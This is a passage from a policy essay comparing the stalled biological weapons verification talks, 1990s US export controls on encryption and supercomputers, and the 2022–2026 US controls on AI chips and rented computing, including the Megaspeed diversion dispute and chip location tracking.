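But the chairman's text met that concern by banning samples on ordinary visits. Rosenberg also notes that American drug plants already underwent more intrusive inspections by the Food and Drug Administration and by countries that imported their products. Many of these plants were also covered by the chemical treaty. European drug companies, some belonging to the same multinationals, worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol.

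She accuses US officials of encouraging the industry's complaints and using them as a "shield" for their own objections. The industry's trade bodies were quiet by 2001, which fits her account. Companies had won the terms that mattered most to them, including the exemption for most drug factories, before Washington rejected the text. Industry opposition therefore did more to weaken the protocol than to end it, and the government's worries about biodefence probably mattered at least as much.

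### The talks since 2022

Members did not seriously return to verification for 21 years. In 2022, Revill and colleagues questioned whether a protocol like the one from the 1990s was still the right goal. They proposed a second expert study, clearer procedures for handling accusations, and stronger permanent institutions.

The review conference that year set up a working group on seven subjects, including verification. The group's mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), gave it 15 meeting days a year, required consensus, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The conference also asked the group to recommend two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to promote the cooperation that developing countries want. Diplomats have drafted the two side by side so that neither advances faster than the other, much as the 1994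 mandate gave each bloc its own subject.

By late 2024, many delegations wanted a special conference in 2025 to adopt both bodies early. Near the end of the group's fifth session, that December, Russia argued that the mandate ruled this out. Supporters of the plan disagreed, but under the consensus rule they could not proceed without Russia, according to CBW Events (2025).

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty using an AI verification system. In 2001, by contrast, the US government had said that even the most intrusive inspections would not work. Zakaria and Naik also recommend new tools, including AI-enabled satellite imaging and portable DNA sequencing. They would combine these with existing health and security reports and grade each country's compliance on a scale, though they accept that nobody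 can verify all biological research. When few countries cheat, most alarms will be false unless the tools are very accurate. In the invented example, inspectors would have to cut their rate of false alarms from 5 percent to about 0.03 percent for half of their alarms to be true.

The United States has not said it wants binding rules for this. At the working group's session in February 2026, delegates agreed that the next review conference should set up another group, on compliance and verification alone. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States wanted the new group to cover only the bans and the duty to destroy stocks. Others wanted it to cover every article, including the promise of cooperation. Delegates also argued over whether to mention "legally-binding" measures, and the United States questioned that wording again in August.

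By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, up from about 60 percent at the start of the February session. The figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because every agreement is provisional until the whole text is settled. The open questions included whether the new bodies would need consensus to act, and how to handle trade sanctions and refused exports, which had also divided the Ad Hoc Group. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

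Even a complete agreement would not create inspectors. It would give members an advisory body on science, a fund and a committee for cooperation, a larger staff, and a new group to discuss verification. They would be roughly where they were on inspections in 1994, when they created the Ad Hoc Group.

The working group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that AI and other advances are making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons. An annual meeting from 14 to 16 December will set the dates of the 2027 review conference, and the one after that is not due until 2032.

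## Encryption and computer-speed controls in the 1990s

While diplomats in Geneva argued over biological inspections, the United States loosened its export controls on encryption software and fast computers. Each control resembles something governments are now trying with AI. Anyone could copy an encryption program once it was published, as with open-weight models today. The computer controls, like today's legal thresholds for AI training, relied on a count of arithmetic operations.

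### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and body armour. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, quotes a department official who said the spread of these products would help foreign intelligence targets hide their communications from the United States. The government wanted to keep reading those communications, so it cared mainly about how strong a product's encryption was.

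The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of its key, a string of bits. An attacker can try every possible key until one works, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. In 1992 the US government agreed to quickly approve mass-market software for export if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. American companies that wanted to sell abroad had to either make a weaker version for export or weaken the product for everyone.

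In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to break a 40-bit key that protected a Netscape web session, using about 120 workstations and two supercomputers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 networked computers that tested some 100 billion keys an hour. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken 82 years. But in July 1998 a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Two months later the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products to almost every country.

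The Clinton administration had tried to offer stronger encryption in exchange for government access to the keys. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. Use was voluntary, and few people wanted the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the access feature and keep the encryption.

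The administration then tied the bargain to exports, letting companies sell 56-bit products abroad for two years from January 1997 if they promised to develop ways of recovering customers' keys. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a product that American officials could unlock. By 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. Ruohonen and Kimppa conclude that the administration's efforts failed at home and abroad. In 1998 Wassenaar's members did agree to control strong encryption by key length, but they exempted shorter keys at the request of the United States and its industry.

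### A book could leave the country but a disk could not

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people strongly encrypt their email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. He gave written evidence in the two lawsuits that most tested the controls.

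Phil Karn, an engineer, brought the first of these lawsuits that a court decided. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department said its export controls did not cover the book. A week later he asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. According to EFF's archive of the case, the department reasoned that each program on the disk was in its own file and was easy to turn into working software. A reader of the book would have to type in the code.

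Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and then sued. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the munitions list. He also rejected Karn's free-speech claim because the rule did not target the content of Karn's speech.

The department's distinction was less silly than its critics made out, because a working file is more useful to most people than a page of code. But it only held back people who were unwilling to type. In 1997 PGP's supporters exported its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a working program. (A large AI model's weights would be much harder to smuggle out this way, since they run to billions of numbers.)

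### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought it was absurd that the controls covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short code that is very hard to reverse. He argued that anyone could build an encryption system out of a published hash function, and he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages, to show how. The code omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

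In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle. The department told him he needed a licence for the program, a set of instructions in English and the academic paper, but it dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which wrote rules with the same basic problem. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export unless the author took adequate steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. The usual exemptions for published software, fundamental research and products already available abroad did not apply. Printed code stayed exempt, but the department reserved the right to control print that was easy to scan.

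In May 1999 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that the US Constitution protects cryptographers' source code as expression, because they use it to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code is different because it can control a machine. The majority replied that source code does not lose protection because it has some practical function, and that people write it partly for other people to read.

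The judges objected most to the licensing system. Officials could refuse any export they thought contrary to national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but that limit did not apply to cases they referred to the President, and applicants could not go to court. The majority held that such a system is an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The ruling left room for some controls. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate harm to national security, an argument that might have justified a ban, and the court expressed no view on compiled code.

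In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson compared source code to a tool. He wrote that most people who obtain an encryption program want to use it, not read it, so exporting one is usually conduct rather than speech. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic.

The majority opinion is not binding, because the court withdrew it later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government changed its rules before that panel heard the case. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, also held that the Constitution protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, had been free to export his textbook but not the programs that went with it. The judges sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

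American courts may therefore treat software as speech, but they have not settled how far the government can restrict it. Both opinions concern code that people can read, so they would give less help to someone publishing AI model weights, which nobody reads to learn an idea.

### What the government kept after January 2000

The Commerce Department lifted most of the controls on 14 January 2000. After a single technical review, companies could sell encryption with keys of any length to private buyers in almost every country, and retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could post source code online after telling the government where to find it. Ruohonen and Kimppa write that the European Union abolished controls on trade between its members the same year, and that the United States then relaxed its rules further for the EU and several other Western countries.

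Companies must still submit certain products for review, report yearly on others, and get a licence for some sales to foreign governments. Exports to embargoed countries remain restricted. Since 2021, people who publish source code have had to notify the government only if the encryption is non-standard.

The old limit kept causing harm after the government dropped it. Many websites and browsers still supported the weak export versions, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force supposedly secure connections to use them. The controls also lost the government goodwill among technical experts. Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner (2014), in *Uncontrolled Global Surveillance*, write that the fight left these experts very wary of export controls. That wariness helps to explain why security researchers reacted so strongly to the American spyware proposal in 2015.

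### A speed limit for computers

The government left the 40-bit limit alone for years, but it kept raising the speed limit for computer exports. It rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from its design rather than measured in a test. In January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost nothing. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Israel, and the limits for those countries caused most of the argument.

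| Date announced | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

A seller needed a licence for any machine above the limit. The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

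The 1996 change relied heavily on a government-commissioned Stanford University study, which concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control and that 7,000-MTOPS machines would be by 1997. One reason was that owners replaced their computers after about two years, and the original sellers then lost track of the old ones.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the study in *Export Controls* (1998). GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for its claim about control and had not assessed what China or Russia could do with faster machines, although that was part of the study's task. GAO testified in 2000 that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the two terms officials used to justify raising the limits.

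After the 1996 change, licence approvals fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military, often without the information they needed. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export law and paid $8.5 million after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

Congress then ordered officials to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sold to a tier 3 country, but China did not agree to inspections until June 1998. Inspectors could confirm only that a computer was in the right building. Experts from the US nuclear laboratories said that an owner could easily hide what the computer was calculating.

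### How ordinary machines caught up

In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and a chip rated at 6,100 was due that autumn. Manufacturers expected to be selling large numbers of eight-chip computers rated at 26,000 by early 2001. The President set the new limit just above that, at 28,000. In effect, the government was predicting which computers would be on sale in six months and raising the limit to stay above them.

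Buyers could also link ordinary machines together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. None of the parts needed a licence. The report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO called the system "ineffective" because it controlled machines one at a time.

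The US government was divided over how well a cluster could replace a single large computer. Scientists at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were easier to build than to run, because without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone machines, while the State Department argued that clusters had made controlling stand-alone machines pointless. Both departments were partly right, because linked machines are good at problems that divide into separate pieces and worse at those whose parts must constantly exchange results.

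The government also sometimes set the limit too high. The President's report to Congress justified the 190,000 limit by saying that ten companies would soon be selling machines of about that speed. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making them. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to. Officials had taken the forecast from the computer industry, whose lobby group had asked for the higher limit. The law required the President to show that buyers could get such machines abroad and to assess their military uses. The reports to Congress repeatedly fell short on both. The August 2000 report, for example, covered only 22 of 172 known military uses.

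Any fixed limit in a fast-moving industry becomes outdated, but frequent updates give companies more chances to push for a higher one. The companies that want a higher limit are usually the ones that know what will be on sale next year.

### The new measure of 2006

MTOPS was also a poor measure of speed. It depended mostly on how fast a processor's clock ran and took little account of how quickly data could reach the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says MTOPS significantly overrated systems built from ordinary chips compared with vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The United States and Japan proposed a replacement, which Wassenaar accepted in 2005 and which took effect in the United States on 24 April 2006.

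The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), adds up the processors in a computer:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of 64-bit arithmetic operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in "weighted teraflops", and the limit for tier 3 countries was 0.75.

One of the guide's examples uses a processor that performs two operations in each cycle of a 2.6-gigahertz clock. Its R is 0.0052, so it adds 0.00156 to the total. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors scores 1.6, more than twice the limit. The same 1,024 processors could instead be split among 256 small servers linked by Ethernet, the standard office network. That cluster would score 0.00624, and so would one with a million of these servers, because the rules count only a cluster's fastest server.

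The drafters had therefore stopped trying to control clusters and concentrated on special-order machines from a few makers, which officials could realistically track. The guide also exempted InfiniBand, a faster standard network that many AI data centres now use, and gave a score of zero to any computer that could not do 64-bit arithmetic. AI training mainly uses numbers shorter than 64 bits, so a specialised AI machine could be very powerful and still score zero.

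GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) looked at the 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002. Under the new limit, 28 of them could go to China, India or Russia without a licence. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use of such machines was impractical and that computers became obsolete in three to six years.

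### Did the controls buy time?

The best defence of both controls is that they delayed rivals, even if they could not stop them. The evidence for this is stronger for computers than for encryption. In 1998 GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, with only three Japanese firms competing globally. Japan had coordinated its controls with the United States since 1984. China's own machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, while the leading American and Japanese companies were competing to sell machines of 20,000 MTOPS or more. Observers estimated that Russia was three to ten years behind the West.

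A delay of that length could matter. The Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that fast computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme more than any other, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. But the controls were only part of the reason for the gap, because Russian computer makers also lacked money and customers. The Commerce Department argued that many military calculations ran well on machines nobody could control. GAO asked for the research behind this claim but received none.

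The encryption controls could not delay the spread of knowledge that was already in bookshops, but they probably delayed its use, because American companies wrote most of the world's popular software and many shipped it with weak encryption or none. American intelligence agencies may have been able to read messages for years longer as a result, but the public cannot measure that benefit, and American customers often got the weaker products too.

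The government could have learned more about the military uses of fast computers. When the Stanford researchers returned to the subject in 1998, they asked US security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which military purposes. They received few answers and concluded that the government was not collecting this information systematically.

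## Export controls on AI chips and rented computing power

In October 2022 the United States again restricted exports of computing hardware above a certain speed, this time for AI chips, which are much easier to track than the ordinary computers of the 1990s. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large AI models, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from three companies. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that this memory accounts for about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. The United States extended its controls to the memory in late 2024, because a Chinese company that designs its own AI chips needs it too.

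Large numbers of working chips are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Investigators can compare a buyer's orders with the electricity available. Grunewald (2026) does this in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* for OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of AI servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

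### The limits and the chips built to fit under them

The US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the score is about the same for either length. The 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second. It later slowed the H100's data links too and called that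 version the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year after the first rule. It dropped the test of data-link speed and added "performance density", which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This makes it harder to escape the rule by selling many small chips in place of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China.

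| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 989.5 | 148 |
| TPP (speed × 16) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Chip area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density (TPP ÷ area) | 19.4 | 2.9 |

Under the 2023 rule, the strictest controls applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density was 5.92 or more. A lower tier began at a TPP of about 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H100 far exceeds all of these thresholds. The H20 falls just below the lower tier, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density slightly under 3.2.

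TPP also leaves out memory speed. During inference, when a trained model writes an answer, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. IFP's *The H20 Problem* estimates that the H20 is 20 percent faster at inference than the banned H100. The rule had restricted training but still allowed the sale of a chip that was good for running models.

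A fixed limit also covers more of the market every year. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the performance per dollar of high-end AI chips was doubling about every two years. Officials in the 1990s responded to similar progress by raising the limit, and the US government partly did so again in 2026.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Kharon, a risk-analysis company, reports that Nvidia was the most prominent AI company to speak out against the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association, in SIA (2025), objected that the government had not formally consulted the industry and had calibrated the rule poorly. In May 2025, the week the rule was due to start, the Trump administration said it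 would not enforce the rule.

According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the decision also left an opening for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips through their units in other countries. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would require licences for these sales. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether the gap had ever existed. If it had, a year of sales was probably legal. If not, the sellers had been breaking the law and no one had stopped them.

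Policy on sales to China itself changed more often. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20. It relented in July, and in August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It also capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). The H200's TPP is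 15,832, the same as the H100's. The new TPP limit is almost nine times the one Nvidia built the H20 to stay under.

China's government was less eager to buy the chips than Chinese companies were. By the end of May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but investingLive (2026) reported that Nvidia had delivered nothing because Beijing had not approved the purchases. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

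### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that can't buy AI chips because of export controls can rent them in another country. It can send its program and data to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and download the finished model. Customs officers can count the servers arriving in Malaysia but can't see who uses them, and the operator can change customers within hours.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, so for years American export controls did not restrict it. The same question of whether remote access counts as an export arises when spyware sellers host the program on their own servers. By November 2026 the House of Representatives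 had passed a bill on remote access, but it had not become law, according to Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule that avoids the 2009 problem by controlling the chips according to who will use them remotely. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has three main parts:

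- **Data centres.** An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China.
- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.
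- **Chip design.** Factories must already presume that an advanced logic chip they make for an outside designer is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some ways of showing this for designers in countries that need licences, or with parent companies there.

The data-centre control also applies to chips that have already left the United States. An operator in Malaysia that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it turns them over to a Chinese customer. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because it drops the usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of American parts.

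According to its text, the rule took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, including for the five countries. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing to the restricted companies and want to continue have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one by then "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also describes a separate 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. Two other accounts describe the 90 days more broadly. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the whole rule takes effect in 90 days, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get licences.

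The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will take comments on its remote access rule until 19 January 2027, but the rule already applies. In 2015, BIS asked for comments on its draft spyware rule before putting it into effect, then withdrew the draft. This time the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

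### How to comply on paper

"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, or about 758 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a total TPP of about 32 million, so renting them in one data centre would now require a licence. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which 758 chips could supply in five months instead of two. A Chinese company could therefore repeat the 2024 V3 training run without any data centre exceeding the limit, although newer models need far more computing.

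The rule adds up computing at one data centre or across "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. A company could therefore rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators without the rule adding them together. Like the computer clusters of the 1990s, that arrangement is poor for training one large model but works well for answering users' questions or running many small experiments. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest, which could be sensible compliance or a way to stay under the limit.

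A rule based on where a company is headquartered is easier to get around because it depends on company records. For example, Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of its directors were in China. Grunewald adds that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security. A lender can have a great deal of influence over a company without being its parent.

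BIS tells data centres and exporters to look into direct and indirect ownership or control, which should expose the crudest shell companies. But a licence is needed only if the seller has "knowledge" of the restricted use, so whether one is needed depends on how hard the seller looks. BIS has also suspended a separate, stricter ownership rule, which extended its blacklist to companies that listed firms own. It first suspended the rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) and has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

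The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what shoppers and social media users see. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model at night, and an operator that doesn't inspect its customers' work, out of respect for their privacy, may not notice.

### Missing chips and the Megaspeed affair

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because they measure different things:

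| Source | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | Chips smuggled into China in 2024, extrapolated from known cases | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | All alleged diversions to the end of 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100 equivalents |
| Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags* | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts |

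At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million H100s. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that its total could be too high, because courts have not tested most of the allegations, or too low, because it omits undiscovered cases. Nanos and colleagues, who sell data on the chip trade, also point to public statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of this gap is normal, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. The category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much.

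Megaspeed is the best-documented disputed case. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request. Grunewald writes that Nvidia found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

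Nvidia disputes the conclusion. It later said that visits to more warehouses had let it identify "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not published a count. In a statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), Nvidia said the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Megaspeed denies smuggling and says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months found no violation.

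The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. They also report that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Yet Bloomberg traced $787 million of Nvidia chips that Megaspeed imported after the cut-off, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, so a customer it has dropped may still find a supplier.

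In November 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), who had run Megaspeed. US intelligence agencies reportedly believed that she passed information to Beijing, but China's embassy called the claim a groundless smear. The board soon brought him back. He had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026). The relationship does not prove anything about the missing chips, and no court has ruled on them.

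Smaller cases also suggest that banned buyers can obtain chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports purchases by institutions that sellers should have recognised from a public list.

### Chips that report where they are

BIS has few staff to track chips after they are sold. In 2025 it reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Its end-use checks have to cover every other kind of controlled product as well as chips. Fortune (2026) describes a system that relies on companies' own compliance programmes.

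Several members of Congress want chips to report their location. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The time this takes sets a maximum distance, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres, so it cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the secret key and putting it in a device nearer the server.

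A location-reporting system might have quickly settled the dispute over the 50,000 chips, at least for those that were plugged in. Chips stored in a warehouse can't report their location, but months without reports from thousands of expensive chips would be grounds for questioning the buyer. The system would not have revealed a problem with Megaspeed's rentals, because it would have tracked the chips, which were supposed to be in Malaysia, and not their users, who were in China.

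Nvidia has publicly opposed building tracking or shut-off features into its chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned it about suspected back doors in the H20, so foreign customers' distrust is a real commercial cost. But the technical objection to tracking seems weak. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026) links to an account by Representative Bill Foster, who says Nvidia told him privately that it could implement chip tracking.

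### The chip makers' case and their influence

Chip makers argue that the controls help their Chinese competitors. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. Chip makers say that sales to China keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and fund American research, while a ban gives Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, a protected market.

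China's conduct in 2026 weakens this argument. When Washington offered the H200, Chinese officials held up purchases and kept supporting domestic suppliers, so China was trying to end its dependence on American chips whether or not they were for sale. The argument is stronger against poorly targeted rules. Patel and colleagues favour some restrictions but warn that lawmakers have not thought through the consequences of the remote-access bill.

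The industry has had considerable influence. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), supporters of strict controls mostly had the upper hand until January 2025. The government then abandoned the Diffusion Rule and allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200, as Nvidia wanted. Grunewald reports that the Justice Department took over the Megaspeed case after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials investigating it, though this doesn't show that the contact caused the transfer. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) describes divisions in the administration that the scandal exposed.

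The November rule shows the limits of this influence. It came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned and had immediate effects. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans.

### The effect on Chinese AI

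The controls have made computing scarce for Chinese developers. In an interview in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a reporter says DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese AI companies, have more money than computing to spend it on. Without the controls they would presumably have bought more chips.

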